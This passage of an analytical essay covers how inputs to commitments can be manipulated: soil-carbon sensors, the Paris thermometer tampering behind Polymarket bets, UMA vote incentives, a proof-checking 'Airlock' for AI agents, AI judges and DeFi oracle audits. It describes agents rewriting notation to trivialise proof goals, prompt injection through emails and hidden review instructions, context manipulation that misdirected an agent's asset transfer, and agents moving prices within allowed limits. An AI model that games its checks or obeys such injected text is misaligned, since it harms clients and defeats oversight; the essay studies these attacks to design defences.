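| Outlier removal | 56% | 28% |
| Joint estimate of carbon and manipulation | −1.3% | 57% |

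The overpayments follow almost directly from the model. For example, the eight sensitivities average 0.53, and using a plain average of the readings led to a 53 per cent overpayment. The figures show how this much manipulation would affect these sensors, but not whether a landowner could dry a field that thoroughly.

In a harder test, which does not assume that readings respond linearly, Song and colleagues altered real spectra to imitate wetter soil and ran the trained models on them. The simple rules went from overstating the carbon by about 14 per cent to understating it by about half. The joint estimate stayed between 17 and 26 per cent too high. The landowner could hardly influence this error, which arose because most of the models overestimate carbon even on unaltered samples.

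The joint estimate is also much less accurate for honest landowners, as the table shows. Song and colleagues reply that random errors average out over many sites, but systematic overpayment does not. This may satisfy someone who buys credits from thousands of fields, but it is less reassuring to a landowner who depends on a single payment for one field.

A buyer could instead pay on the more accurate weighted average and require a deposit that the landowner loses if the estimate of s is suspiciously high. A threshold that wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest landowners catches only 7.7 per cent of those whose manipulation equals 20 per cent of the true value, so the deposit has to be very large. In an example with a typical one-hectare site, honest credits are worth $4,269 and this manipulation adds $483, but deterring it takes a deposit of $17,785. An honest landowner would have a 5 per cent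 chance of losing that deposit. The expected loss is about $890, more than a cheat would have gained, so I would not expect many landowners to sign.

Song and colleagues describe other limits to the guarantee. They built the moisture effect from known absorption bands, because no open dataset has the same soils measured both wet and dry. Moisture is also only one kind of interference, and a landowner who can choose among several may find one that affects all the sensors about equally. Their method does not establish that a sample came from the right field. Somebody who carted in richer soil would raise every reading by the full difference in carbon, which is the case that the theorem rules out. If all eight reporters agree to add the same amount to their reports, they receive no penalty and the collusion cannot be detected from the reports.

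### A thermometer in Paris

Bettors may already have tried something similar with the weather. On the evenings of 6 and 15 April 2026, instruments at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris recorded a sharp rise in temperature, followed by a quick fall. DL News reports that a handful of new Polymarket accounts won large bets on the Paris weather on those two days. Newswav puts the winnings at $34,000. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) found that betting on each day was more than double the usual volume for April.

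France's weather service, Météo-France, inspected the station and filed a tampering complaint with the airport police, citing physical findings on one instrument and the sensor data. NPR (2026) reports that one trader deleted their Polymarket account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. Users of online forums suggested a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer, but nobody had verified either, and the police were still investigating in late April. The evidence for tampering is therefore stronger than the evidence about who did it or how.

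If somebody did warm the thermometer, they needed very little money or skill. A bet on the day's highest temperature would be especially easy to win this way, since one false peak is enough, as one distorted price at noon is for A. But a hairdryer affects only one instrument, unlike the drying of a whole field, and another sensor in Paris showed no such spike. If the bet had used the median of three separate stations, a cheat would have had to warm two of them at about the same time.

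### Outcomes settled by vote

Many bets concern facts that no instrument can measure. One Polymarket question asked whether Ukraine's President Zelensky would wear a suit before July 2025. He appeared in a single-breasted jacket with patch pockets and matching trousers, and the press disagreed about whether this was a suit. Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark's *SoK* (2026), a survey of prediction markets, lists this among several ambiguously worded questions.

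On Polymarket, which uses the oracle service UMA, a proposed outcome stands if nobody challenges it. A first challenge can cancel the proposal and start a new request for an answer, and a later one can send the question to a vote by holders of UMA's token. In votes of this kind, people lock up tokens to take part, and each vote is weighted by the number of tokens behind it. Those on the winning side receive a reward, while the others receive none and may lose some of their tokens.

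Disputes are rare. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, which reconstructs Polymarket's records from the blockchain, counted 159,447 proposed outcomes and 1,604 disputes, about one per hundred proposals. This is consistent with most questions having obvious answers, but it does not show that 99 per cent of the answers were correct, because a false outcome that nobody challenged would look the same in the records as a true one.

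The study also found that the rules of a bet can change while it is open. It counted 1,549 clarifications by the questions' creators. When it matched clarifications to requests for an answer, 83 per cent came after the request had opened but before anyone had proposed an outcome. These clarifications did not necessarily come after the event, because newer versions of the system often open the request days before a proposal arrives, and possibly before the event itself. Still, whoever writes the clarifications can influence the outcome without altering the facts or casting a vote.

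When a question does go to a vote, the rewards favour voting with the majority, even if the majority is wrong. The majority usually votes for the truth, because that is the obvious answer for voters to expect from one another. They can expect it less when the question is ambiguous or when a large holder has visibly backed the wrong answer. Rahman and colleagues give the example of a disputed question about whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with President Trump before April 2025.

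A voter who has also bet on the outcome has a further reason to vote falsely. Suppose a voter's bets pay $200,000 if the false outcome wins, and voting with the losing side costs $10,000. The other voters are divided, so the false outcome has a 40 per cent chance of winning if this voter votes truthfully and a 60 per cent chance if they vote falsely. Either way, the voter has a 40 per cent chance of paying the $10,000 penalty, so the penalty does not affect the choice. Voting falsely adds $40,000 to the expected value of the bets.

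The penalty works much better when almost everyone else will vote for the truth. If a false vote raises the false outcome's chance only from 1 to 2 per cent, it adds $2,000 to the expected value of the voter's bets but about $9,700 to the expected penalty. The protection therefore depends on voters trusting one another to vote truthfully, and it is weakest on the close questions that are most likely to reach a vote.

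It also depends on how widely the tokens are held. Rahman and colleagues found that the five largest UMA wallets controlled 45.6 per cent of the votes, and that the largest 13 had more than 65 per cent, enough to pass a result. One person can hold several wallets, so the number of people in control could be smaller. A party that already has many tokens does not have to buy votes, so its cost k is only the penalties it risks and any fall in the value of its tokens. If attacks lower the token's price, the next attacker can buy votes more cheaply.

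Rahman and colleagues favour secret ballots, randomly chosen panels, and larger panels on appeal. A secret ballot makes it harder for voters to follow a large holder, but a voter who has bet on the outcome still wants to win. Barring such voters would deal with the conflict directly, but the same person can vote from one address and bet from another.

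## What a proof about an AI agent's commitment leaves to its inputs

An AI agent decides what to do as it goes along, so nobody can bind it to a fixed action the way A's contract binds the deposit. A commitment about an agent has to limit choices it has not yet made. Ciliberto and colleagues, whose travel contract appeared earlier, do this by requiring a mathematical proof before each action. They also state what the proofs assume about the outside world, and a manipulated input can defeat the commitment by making one of those assumptions false.

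### A proof for every action

The agent runs inside a program called the Airlock and can act only through tools that the contract allows, such as one that books a hotel. With each request to use a tool, it submits a proof that the action will not break any of the contract's clauses. The Airlock checks the proof and runs the tool only if the proof is correct. Otherwise it returns an error, and the agent can try something else. The Airlock can be a fairly simple program because checking a proof is easy, even though finding one may take a lot of work. Both parties can verify which version of it is running.

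The Airlock keeps records, such as the money committed so far and the hotels booked. Let s be the state of these records, and let C(s) mean that they satisfy every clause. Each tool comes with a model listing the states the records might pass through while the tool runs. The agent must prove that C(s′) holds for every state s′ the model allows from any compliant state s consistent with what the agent can see. The model must also allow at least one state. Otherwise, a request the model did not cover would pass automatically, because there would be no states to check.

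In the travel contract, the agent has 2,000 euros for three nights. A fixed rule of at most 600 euros a night would protect the budget, but it would also rule out a room at 900 euros followed by two at 500, which total 1,900. An agent that supplies proofs can book all three. If the third room cost 650 euros instead, the total would be 2,050 and no valid proof would exist.

The Airlock writes the statement the agent has to prove. Ciliberto and colleagues report that agents using another proof-checking system changed the notation so that a hard statement became a trivial one, which they then proved.

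The result is a theorem that the records satisfy the clauses at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, regardless of the agent's goals. It assumes that the checker accepts only correct proofs, that the models include everything that can happen to the records, and that the Airlock runs as designed. A control routine also has to keep the records compliant between requests, by closing the contract if necessary. Suppose an email tricks the agent into trying to send the family's passport to a stranger. The Airlock blocks the request because the stranger is not the approved consulate, even if nobody recognizes the email as an attack.

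### Fidelity and adequacy

The family cares about its money and its hotel rooms, but the theorem so far covers only records. Ciliberto and colleagues use two assumptions to connect the records to the money and rooms. Let w be the state of the relevant part of the world. ρ(w, s) means that the records s are a valid description of w, and Safe(w) means that the parties have the protection they wanted.

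Fidelity requires the records to remain a valid description of the world. If ρ(w, s) holds when an operation starts, it must still hold for every pair of world and records that the operation can reach, even if other people make changes in the meantime. The records must also describe the world correctly when the contract starts.

Adequacy requires the clauses to be strong enough. For every w and s,

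if ρ(w, s) and C(s), then Safe(w).

The world-safety theorem combines these conditions with the earlier result. The proofs keep C(s) true and fidelity keeps ρ(w, s) true, so by adequacy Safe(w) holds at every instant until the contract closes.

A payment ledger shows how a contract can meet both conditions. Before the Airlock sends a payment instruction, it records the most the merchant may charge. If the payment company enforces these limits, the charges cannot exceed the recorded total. The clause keeps the recorded total within the budget, so the charges stay within the budget too.

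If the ledger recorded spending only when a receipt arrived, the agent could send a payment of 1,200 euros and, before the receipt came back, prove that another 1,200 would fit within the 2,000-euro budget. The Airlock would approve both. Recording the limit before sending the payment prevents this, but the argument still relies on the payment company to enforce its limits, which no proof about the agent can guarantee.

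The meaning of a record also matters. If the hotel cancels on Tuesday, "the booking service confirmed this room on Monday" remains true, but "the hotel is holding this room" becomes false. The first record is easier to keep accurate but gives the family less protection.

### A true quote from a manipulated market

Ciliberto and colleagues describe an agent that manages a small investment portfolio, reading price quotes from a market-data service and placing orders through a broker. A recorded quote is faithful if the service reported that price at that time, even if the price has since changed. In their example of a protection, the agent never commits more than a given amount of money and never discloses the portfolio publicly. Moving a price does not defeat either part, since the records can count each pending order at its maximum cost.

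A client would probably also want protection against overpaying. Suppose the contract says the agent may pay at most 1 per cent more than the latest quote. The company that provides the agent owns 20,000 shares in a rarely traded firm, normally worth $10 each. The company bids the price up to $15, the service reports $15, and the agent buys all 20,000 shares from the company at that price, so the client pays $300,000 for shares worth $200,000.

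Every proof in this case could be correct. The recorded quote is faithful because the service did report $15, and the purchase satisfied the clause, but the client did not get the protection it wanted. Adequacy is supposed to rule out this combination, so the gap is in adequacy. Ciliberto and colleagues do not discuss this manipulation, and the conclusion about adequacy is an inference from their definitions. A's promise to B has the same gap, since the pool did show $0.80 at noon.

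The drafters could define a faithful quote as one that matches the share's normal value. The clause would then be adequate, but the provider's trades would make the record unfaithful, so the problem would move from the clause to the record. They could also assume that outsiders never push the quoted price more than 1 per cent from its normal value. The theorem would apply again, but somebody would have to show that the assumption was true.

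The cost of manipulation, k, does not appear in either condition. Adequacy covers every possible world, including those that would be very expensive to bring about, so a strict reading would rule out any clause that depends on a market price. A client who accepts some risk therefore needs both the proof, which establishes what the agent can do for a given quote, and the binding condition, which tests whether anyone would profit from changing the quote.

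The agent can also move the price from inside the Airlock. In a very thin market, its own purchase may set the next quote, so it could buy a few shares at 1 per cent above the latest quote, wait for the new quote and buy again. After 41 purchases the price would have risen by half, even though each purchase complied with the clause. Measuring the limit from the previous day's closing price would stop this climb, but would not help if a provider had already pushed up that closing price.

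### What isolation covers

The theorem applies to every agent only if agents cannot act outside the Airlock. Suppose an agent kept its own password to the payment account and used it to spend 5,000 euros. Either the ledger would not change and fidelity would fail, because the ledger would no longer describe the world, or it would change and show a broken clause. Tool models that left out this possibility would be wrong. If they allowed for it during any operation, the agent could never prove that an action was safe, so it could do nothing.

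Ciliberto and colleagues therefore assume the agent is isolated. It runs in a sandbox with no network connection, except to the company that hosts its AI model if the contract allows that. Passwords and other credentials stay with the Airlock. An engineer can then check the tools once, with the agent switched off, and the results apply to any agent.

Isolation removes many ways to influence an input. The agent cannot open a second brokerage account or write fake hotel reviews unless the contract gives it a tool to do so. But the permitted tools may be enough to influence an input, as in the 41 purchases. The portfolio agent can also publish posts on a social network, and might use them to talk up a share.

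Isolation does not restrict the agent's owner, its business partners or other copies of the agent that run elsewhere. The definition of the agent covers only its model, the code that drives it and any processes they start. Everything else is part of the outside world, and the models of that world must cover what it might do. Such a model might include the assumption that a price changes by at most a certain amount each minute. If the owner can change the price faster than that, even the guarantee about the records no longer applies.

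The owner and the agent can work together without communicating. A company that builds a trading agent can program it to buy a particular share at two o'clock, and the company can then push up the price a minute before. If the company also hosts the agent's AI model, it receives whatever the agent sends to the model, which may include the client's plans. If the company traded on that information, the agent would have influenced the market through a channel that isolation was meant to close.

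Copies of an agent might also coordinate without a plan. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind proposal for governing markets of AI agents, cites economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high just by observing the market. The proposal would require every agent, including those created by other agents, to have a permanent identity tied to its verified legal owner. This would reveal when two accounts have the same owner, but a partner with its own legal identity would still look unrelated.

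A counterparty should therefore apply the binding condition to the owner and its partners as a group. The payoff from manipulation includes all their gains, and k is the lowest cost at which any of them can change the input.

### Verdicts by AI models

No formula can settle whether a hotel suits a family, so the travel contract requires a rating of at least 7 out of 10 from an AI model. The record of that rating is faithful if the agreed model gave it in response to the agreed prompt. The rating's adequacy depends on whether the family would like the hotel.

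The contract's rule that the first rating stands matters because a model may give a different rating if asked again. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models judge which of two answers was better, 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6 per cent of the verdicts differed from the model's usual verdict on that task. The models were not recent, and the answers were deliberately close in quality, so this was a severe test.

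If an unsuitable hotel has a 13.6 per cent chance of passing each time the agent asks, the chance of at least one pass is 52 per cent after five requests and 77 per cent after ten. If the contract records only the first verdict, the chance stays at 13.6 per cent. The contract could lower it further by recording the majority verdict from a fixed number of runs. In Yagubyan's data, 11 runs were enough on average to reproduce the 50-run majority with 95 per cent probability.

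The rule does not protect the evidence itself. A new photo may justify another request, unless the contract restricts when the judge may reconsider.

The agency can get around the rule by rehearsing. It knows the model and the prompt, so if it can also run the model, it can try a hundred selections of photos in private and submit the one that scores highest. The Airlock then receives only one request. Ciliberto and colleagues do not describe rehearsal, but they accept that a hotel could write its description to win a good rating without being a good hotel. They suggest that the parties specify what evidence the judge receives and test the judge on misleading examples before signing.

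A review could also contain hidden instructions telling the judge to give full marks. If such instructions mislead the agent, the Airlock can still block a harmful request. It has no such check on the judge, because the parties have agreed to treat the judge's verdict as the truth.

Tomašev and colleagues propose AI judges for contracts between agents more generally. A judge would receive the finished work and the contract's requirements and return a pass or a fail, which a smart contract would act on. They say the judges must be robust against manipulation, and that independent bodies should provide them and face strict performance tests. Agents doing high-stakes work would also deposit a bond, which they would lose if an independent AI overseer found that they had acted maliciously or negligently. Someone who could mislead that overseer might get an honest agent's bond confiscated.

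### How reliable AI judges are

Good models judge ordinary cases well. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models, the newest from March 2026. On 350 items with objectively correct answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged about 96 per cent correctly, while several older or smaller models managed only about 65 per cent. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on a test based on human preferences but twentieth on the one with correct answers, so the parties should test a judge on the kind of question it will decide under their contract.

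A judge can be consistent and still biased. Norman and colleagues found that two models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, nearly always repeated their verdicts but tended to favour an answer because of its position. Qwen chose one position about 69 per cent of the time, when an unbiased judge would have chosen it half the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that more accurate judges were less sensitive to order, but reordering still sometimes changed their verdicts. A party that controls the order in which the judge sees the evidence can exploit this bias, and the biased verdict becomes permanent once it is recorded.

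Some LLM judges also rely more on the records they receive than on the evidence. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether four judges noticed citations to documents that had since been replaced. Given a correct record of the replacements, they caught nearly all of them, as a simple lookup would have done. In 24 cases the record had a gap. Even when the judges had a code for reporting that the record conflicted with the evidence, Gemini used it in 14 cases and the other three rarely or never did. The results come from one collection of documents and are not a claim about judges in general, but they suggest that a party who controls the record may be able to mislead a judge without altering the documents.

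Judges of real events are most accurate when an official source gives a clear answer. Allen and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, settled 1,660 Polymarket bets with 89.3 per cent accuracy overall and 99.7 per cent on sports. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports the accuracy on politics and cryptocurrency as 84 to 85 per cent. People's answers on UMA, the oracle that Polymarket uses, were 98.2 per cent accurate. Newer models would probably do better than GPT-4o.

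Disputed bets are harder. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) compared five models' answers with UMA's final rulings on 259 such bets, and the lowest-scoring model agreed with 71 per cent of the rulings. Agreement with UMA is an imperfect measure of accuracy, because a few large token holders control much of the vote and a ruling may be wrong.

All these figures measure mistakes on evidence that nobody had prepared to fool the judge, so they are little help in estimating how hard the judge is to manipulate. A judge that is wrong in 4 per cent of ordinary cases could be wrong in most cases where a party has practised fooling it.

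Allen and colleagues suggest three ways to deal with the errors: using AI judges only where little is at stake, letting people review disputed verdicts, or having the model decline to answer when it is unsure. Keeping payouts small also discourages manipulation by limiting what someone can gain from a false verdict. Human review and declining to answer both slow the contract down, which may suit a party that wants to delay payment. Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Allen and colleagues cite research in which debate between models lowered their accuracy, and several judges that see the same misleading photos may well make the same mistake.

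### Who can write to an agent's inputs

An agent reads much more than prices and verdicts. Some inputs determine whether an action satisfies the contract, so a false value can make a harmful action pass. Others only influence what the agent decides to request. The Airlock protects well against false inputs of this second kind because it blocks any request that would break a clause, but the agent may still make a poor choice that the contract permits, or fail to finish the task.

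| Input | Who can write to it | What a false value can do despite valid proofs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Airlock's own ledger | Only the Airlock's routines, if isolation holds | Let the agent exceed a limit, if a faulty routine records the wrong amount |
| Tool results, such as a booking confirmation | The service that answers, and anyone who can change the facts it reports | Release payment for work that nobody has done |
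| Market quotes | Anyone who trades in the market, and the service that reports the price | Let an overpriced purchase pass a price limit |
| An AI judge's verdict | Whoever supplies or arranges the evidence, and whoever runs the model | Approve an unsuitable hotel |
| Retrieved documents and web pages | Their authors, the site's operator and people who post reviews or comments | Steer the agent towards a bad choice that the clauses allow |
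| Shared databases | Every person or agent with permission to add entries | Mislead many agents at once, or bury useful entries |
| The agent's memory | The agent, and anyone whose text it has saved | Carry a false belief or instruction into later tasks |
| Messages from other agents | The sender, or someone impersonating the sender | Persuade the agent to accept a worse deal within its limits |

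An input can move from one group to the other. While the agent is browsing, a hotel review only influences the agent's choice, but once the judge uses the review for a rating, it helps determine whether the agent complied.

Attacks through memory and context have already worked in experiments. Allen and colleagues describe researchers who manipulated the context of an agent on the ElizaOS platform and got it to transfer assets to the wrong place. An Airlock could have refused a transfer to an unapproved account, but it would have allowed a transfer to an approved account for a false reason, unless a clause required evidence for that reason.

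Tomašev and colleagues recommend that agents get outside data through vetted gateways instead of browsing the web freely, and that the market filter out hidden instructions before agents read them. For shared databases, they suggest a fee that rises when a new entry largely repeats existing ones, which would make it expensive to flood a database with copies of a false claim. The fee would do less to deter someone who needs only one false entry, because it would be low for an entry unlike any other unless somebody also checked whether the entry was true.

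## How a counterparty can audit the inputs

B can work out before signing whether A's promise would bind, because the contract's code, the pool's reserves and past trades are all public. The audit has seven steps:

1. List every outside value that the code reads, including times, balances and any address that an administrator can change. The result is an inventory of inputs.
2. Trace each input back to the fact it reports. This gives the path from the fact to the code.
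3. At each point on the path, name everyone who can influence the input, and mark the committing party and its associates among them.
4. Estimate the least that these people would lose by moving the input to each level that changes the code's action. This gives a schedule of costs.
5. Add up what they would gain, including gains from other contracts that use the same input.
6. Find the worst action the code would take over all the inputs they could reach for less than that gain. The counterparty can rely on nothing better than this.
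7. Accept the commitment, change its size, redesign it or refuse it.

A should carry out the same audit against B, since B can push the reading down when the token is above $0.80.

### What A's contract reads

The first three steps give B this table:

| Input | Fact it reports | Who can influence it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The pool's dollar and token balances | The token's price in the wider market | Anyone who trades with the pool or supplies it, including A; whoever controls the token's code |
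| The time of the reading | Whether noon has come | Whoever sends the trigger, and the validator who orders the block |
| The pool's address | Which market counts | Nobody if the code fixes it; otherwise an administrator |
| The deposit | Whether A's $1 million is there | The issuer of the dollar token, if it can freeze balances |

If an administrator could change the pool's address, an administrator friendly to A could point the contract at a pool A had created. This would take one transaction, and the cost of moving the original pool would no longer matter.

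The token's own code is easy to overlook. In *Price is Only the Symptom*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 276 attacks on decentralized finance between October 2020 and March 2026, which took about $524 million. In 27.2 per cent of them, the victim used the current state of a market directly as a price, as A's contract does. In another 26.1 per cent, a flaw on the token's side let someone change a pool's balance without an ordinary trade. For example, the token LUME had a function that let anyone destroy other people's tokens, and an attacker used it to destroy tokens in a pool.

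If A's token had such a function, A could destroy 1.8 million of the pool's 14.3 million tokens and raise the price from $0.70 to $0.80 for little more than a transaction fee. The $44,600 estimate holds only if trading is the cheapest way to change the balances. B cannot assume that an ordinary audit report covers this problem. Wu and colleagues also examined 91 related findings from Code4rena, a site where people compete to find flaws in contracts, and few involved it. They suggest that projects careful enough to seek an audit may already avoid it.

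A contract's own balance can be an input too. The lending platform Onyx calculated the value of a deposit receipt by dividing the tokens it held by the number of receipts outstanding. An attacker sent Onyx tokens without taking receipts in return. This raised the calculated value of the existing receipts, and the attacker then borrowed too much against them.

### Comparing the cost with the gain

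In the fourth step, B needs to work out what manipulation would cost A at every true price at which A owes money. In the $10 million pool, raising the reading to $0.80 costs A about $400 if the token's true price is $0.79, $44,600 if it is $0.70 and $207,000 if it is $0.60. These figures assume that A cannot reverse its trade within one transaction. B can ensure this by having the contract read the price recorded at the end of the previous block.

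In the fifth step, B searches the blockchain for other contracts that read the same pool. Suppose it finds one in which A will owe another buyer $500,000 if the noon price is below $0.80. A's total gain from one manipulation, G, is then at least $1.5 million.

The sixth step combines these results. If p(x) is the payment B receives when the code reads x, then at a true price of t B can rely on

min p(x), over every x with k(t, x) ≤ G.

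With $1.5 million to lose, A could multiply the pool's price by about 2.16. A could therefore push the price to $0.80 from anywhere above about $0.37, and the contract would pay B nothing. B can rely on the contract only when the token is below about $0.37, even though it appears to protect B at any price below $0.80.

For a contract with many possible payments, this calculation is cautious, because A would rarely spend all of G to reach the lowest one.

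### Resizing or redesigning the promise

B should not accept the contract as it stands. Cutting the payment to $40,000, slightly less than the cost of manipulation, would not protect B. A would still move the price to save $500,000 on its other contract, and B would lose its payment as a side effect. Even without the other contract, the smaller promise would fail whenever the token was between about 70.5 and 80 cents.

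A deeper market would work, but it needs about $224 million on the dollar side for a $1 million promise. B could also use the median of the pool's price and the prices on two outside exchanges. If moving the price on either exchange would cost A $2 million, moving the median would cost about $2.04 million, since A needs to move only the pool and one exchange.

Using a 30-minute average of the existing pool raises the cost of manipulation to $6.7 million when the token trades at $0.70. The promise is still weak near the threshold, because holding the price at $0.80 for half an hour costs less than $1.5 million if the token is above about $0.75.

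A graduated payout deals with this weakness. The earlier version pays $1 million at $0.60 or below, falling steadily to nothing at $0.80. If it used the 30-minute average as its input, A would owe $500,000 at $0.70. Raising the average by one cent would save A $50,000 and cost it about $75,000, but smaller pushes cost far less. Ignoring fees and A's other contract, A's most profitable choice is to raise the average by a third of a cent, which gains it about $8,300 and reduces B's payment by about $17,000. B still gets about 97 per cent of what it is owed.

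The parties could instead keep the original reading and have A post a bond, which it forfeits if the pool's price at noon was more than 5 per cent away from the wider market. With an 80 per cent chance of forfeiture, the bond must be about $1.8 million to outweigh a gain of $1.5 million. If the bond goes to B, B may distort the price itself to collect it. The contract also needs another source for the wider market's price, and that source needs its own audit. If the source is available at noon and hard to manipulate, the contract might as well read it instead of the pool's price. A bond makes more sense when the better source is only available later.

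This is how the designs compare when the token is at $0.70:

| Design | Cost to A of escaping | What B can rely on | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original contract | $44,600 | Nothing | |
| Payment cut to $40,000 | $44,600 | Nothing while A has its other contract; otherwise $40,000 | Very little protection |
| Market with $224 million on the dollar side | $1 million | $1 million | The token may not have such a market |
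| Median of the pool and two exchanges | $2.04 million | $1 million | Somebody must report the exchanges' prices |
| 30-minute average | $6.7 million | $1 million | Slow, and costs only about $47,000 to move for someone who builds two blocks in a row |
| Graduated payout on a 30-minute average | More than A would save | About $483,000 | Smaller payment, and the average's own weaknesses |
| Bond of $1.8 million | About $1.5 million on average | $1 million | Needs another reliable source |

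For this pool, the graduated payout on an average is probably B's best choice, as long as B can wait half an hour and A is unlikely to control successive blocks. If the token traded only in a tiny pool, or if B could not estimate k at all, B should refuse.

### How wrong a price may be

Software can help with the sixth step. *Safeguarding DeFi Smart Contracts against Oracle Deviations* (Deng, Du and colleagues, 2024) presents OVer, a tool that works out how wrong a price can be before a contract becomes unsafe. OVer turns the contract's checks into formulas, then uses a solver, a program that tests whether formulas can all be true together, to search for the largest safe error. For a lending platform, an error is unsafe if it allows a loan worth more than its collateral.

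A simple case shows what the solver is looking for. Suppose a platform lends up to a fraction c of the collateral's value. If the reported price of the collateral is too high by a fraction δ, and the price of the borrowed asset is too low by the same fraction, a loan can reach c(1 + δ)/(1 − δ) of the collateral's true value. It reaches the full value when

δ = (1 − c)/(1 + c).

With c = 0.7, this gives 17.6 per cent. OVer, which searches in steps, gives 17 per cent for the lending platform Compound at that setting. It gives 8 per cent for Aave, which lends a larger share of the collateral's value.

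Deng and colleagues compared these limits with ether prices on the most volatile days between June 2020 and September 2022. Prices from the Chainlink feed moved by up to 13.9 per cent within 33 minutes, and prices in one Uniswap pool moved by up to 42.5 per cent between two updates. They concluded that six of the seven platforms they studied had been unsafe at times. This may overstate the danger, because the price change between two updates is the largest possible error, not a measured one. The limits also assume that both prices are wrong at once, in opposite directions.

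OVer extracted the formulas from each of the ten contracts in under ten seconds, but its solver ran past the two-minute limit when the model covered three assets for Compound or two for Aave. The user also has to choose which functions and safety conditions to analyse.

OVer also does not estimate how much it would cost to produce an error. Producing a 17 per cent rise would cost about $62,000 in A's pool and far more in a busy market, so the fourth step is still necessary.

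### Safeguards inside the contract

A contract can check its inputs before acting on them. These checks make some manipulations harder, but each can also stop the contract from working when it should.

Arora and colleagues propose one such check, a bound on price changes. They tested it on three years of market data and reported that, with suitable settings, it gave up to 99.999 per cent confidence against trades that exploit small price gaps. Xiong and colleagues combined averaging with a limit that adapts to the market. In the attack they reproduced, this cut the distortion from more than half to under 5 per cent. However, a fixed limit of 10 per cent per half hour would probably have rejected some genuine moves in ether's price on the volatile days that Deng and colleagues studied. It would also reject the true price after a sudden crash in A's token, which is when B most needs to be paid.

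A tolerance that ignores transaction size can also allow large thefts. A 1 per cent error on $100 million is $1 million. Deng and colleagues suggest limiting the profit from a single transaction instead.

Contracts can reject reports that are too old, but the order of operations matters. The lending service Kashi's code updated the exchange rate only after checking whether a borrower had enough collateral, so it could approve a loan that the new rate would have ruled out. But a contract that rejects old reports has no price when the reporters fail or the network is congested, which may happen during a crash. A party that gains from delay might cause the interruption.

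Some contracts use an older price so that people have time to notice a false one. Deng and colleagues simulated the one-hour delay used by the lending platform MakerDAO. The delay reduced the error from 12.6 to 7.8 per cent in one case, but over another period it raised the largest error from 3.3 to 15.3 per cent because the market moved during the delay.

Requiring independent sources to agree makes it harder to get a false price accepted but easier to block a true one. Suppose A's contract compares the pool with an outside feed and rejects the reading if they differ by more than 5 per cent. A can create that difference for about $6,000, so the contract must not return the deposit when it rejects a reading. If it keeps the deposit locked and tries again later, A can still pay $6,000 each time to postpone the payment.

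An exposure cap limits how much money can depend on an input. A lending platform might accept no more than $50,000 worth of a rarely traded token as collateral, measured at its price before any sudden rise. This limits the loss without requiring anyone to recognize an attack. But once the cap is full, the platform has to turn away honest borrowers, and somebody could fill it on purpose. A cap in one contract also doesn't limit exposure in other contracts that use the same input.

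A pause lets an operator stop the contract when something looks wrong, but the operator's decision then becomes another input that A would like to control. If A could pause its contract at 11:59 and recover the deposit when a deadline passed, it would not need to manipulate the price. Pauses also have to be fast. In *Following Devils' Footprint* (2025), Zhang, He and colleagues ran a detector called SmartCat on two blockchains for 50 days. It raised alarms 43 seconds, 112 seconds and about 17 minutes before three successful attacks, but the researchers could not reach the victims in time. An automatic pause might have stopped the attacks, though it would also risk freezing the contract after every false alarm.

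### What manipulation detectors find

SmartCat is one of seven detectors that Wu and colleagues compared. Some detectors analyze the possible victim's code, and others search transactions for signs of an attack. SmartCat looks for programs that attackers place on a blockchain before an attack.

| Detector | What it examines | Attacks found | False alarms among 441 sound applications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
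| SmartCat | The attacker's program | 139 of 276 | Not tested |
| GPTScan | The victim's source code, with a language model | 134 of 276 | 54 |
| DeFiTainter | The victim's compiled code | 96 of 276 | 7 |
| PMDetector | The victim's source code, with a language model | 87 of 276 | 13 |
| DeFiRanger | Transactions | 69 of 276 | 0 |
| DeFiScope | Transactions | 76 of 95 | 0 |
| DeFort | Transactions | 50 of 95 | 0 |

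Wu and colleagues took the figures for DeFiScope and DeFort from earlier papers, which used a smaller set of attacks, so the 80 per cent rate for DeFiScope is not comparable with the others.

Of the five tools tested on the full set, SmartCat found the most attacks, 50.4 per cent, but B cannot use it before signing because it needs an attacker's program and none exists yet. B cannot use the transaction-based tools before signing either. Of the tools that B could run on the contract itself, GPTScan found the most attacks but also raised the most false alarms.

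Among the cases it could analyse, GPTScan found 56 per cent of the attacked contracts and raised false alarms on 13 per cent of the sound ones. If B initially thinks the contract has a 20 per cent chance of being vulnerable, an alarm raises this to about 51 per cent and a clean result lowers it to about 11 per cent, so neither result is enough to decide whether the contract is vulnerable.

The tools mostly miss attacks because they search for patterns that their designers listed in advance. GPTScan uses names and keywords to choose which functions a language model will examine. The contract for the token WSM took its sale price directly from a market quote, in a function called fetchPrice. GPTScan did not select that function, so the model never examined the flaw. DeFiTainter follows suspicious values through the code, but only from a fixed list of starting points to a fixed list of dangerous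 operations.

Many of the false alarms come from skipping the third step of the audit, when B asks who can influence a value. Seven of PMDetector's 13 false alarms arose from unsupported assumptions about outside data. The tool could show that a price affected a payment, but not that an attacker could realistically control the price.

SmartCat did much better in its developers' test, probably because the later study covered a wider range of attacks. Zhang and colleagues report that it found 77 of 84 attack programs, flagged 68 of the 84 before the attack began, and raised two false alarms on 8,000 harmless programs. SmartCat's rules describe manipulated pools, and it found 74 per cent of attacks that changed a pool's token balance but only 38 per cent of those that distorted the value of deposit receipts, as at Onyx. It also misses attacks spread over several transactions, so it would protect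 poorly against someone who bought a token slowly.

The same test suggests that public records leave out many small attacks. Zhang and colleagues ran SmartCat on about 770,000 contracts and identified 616 attack programs, only 19 of which had appeared in public reports. The unreported ones accounted for $0.96 million of the $9.25 million stolen.

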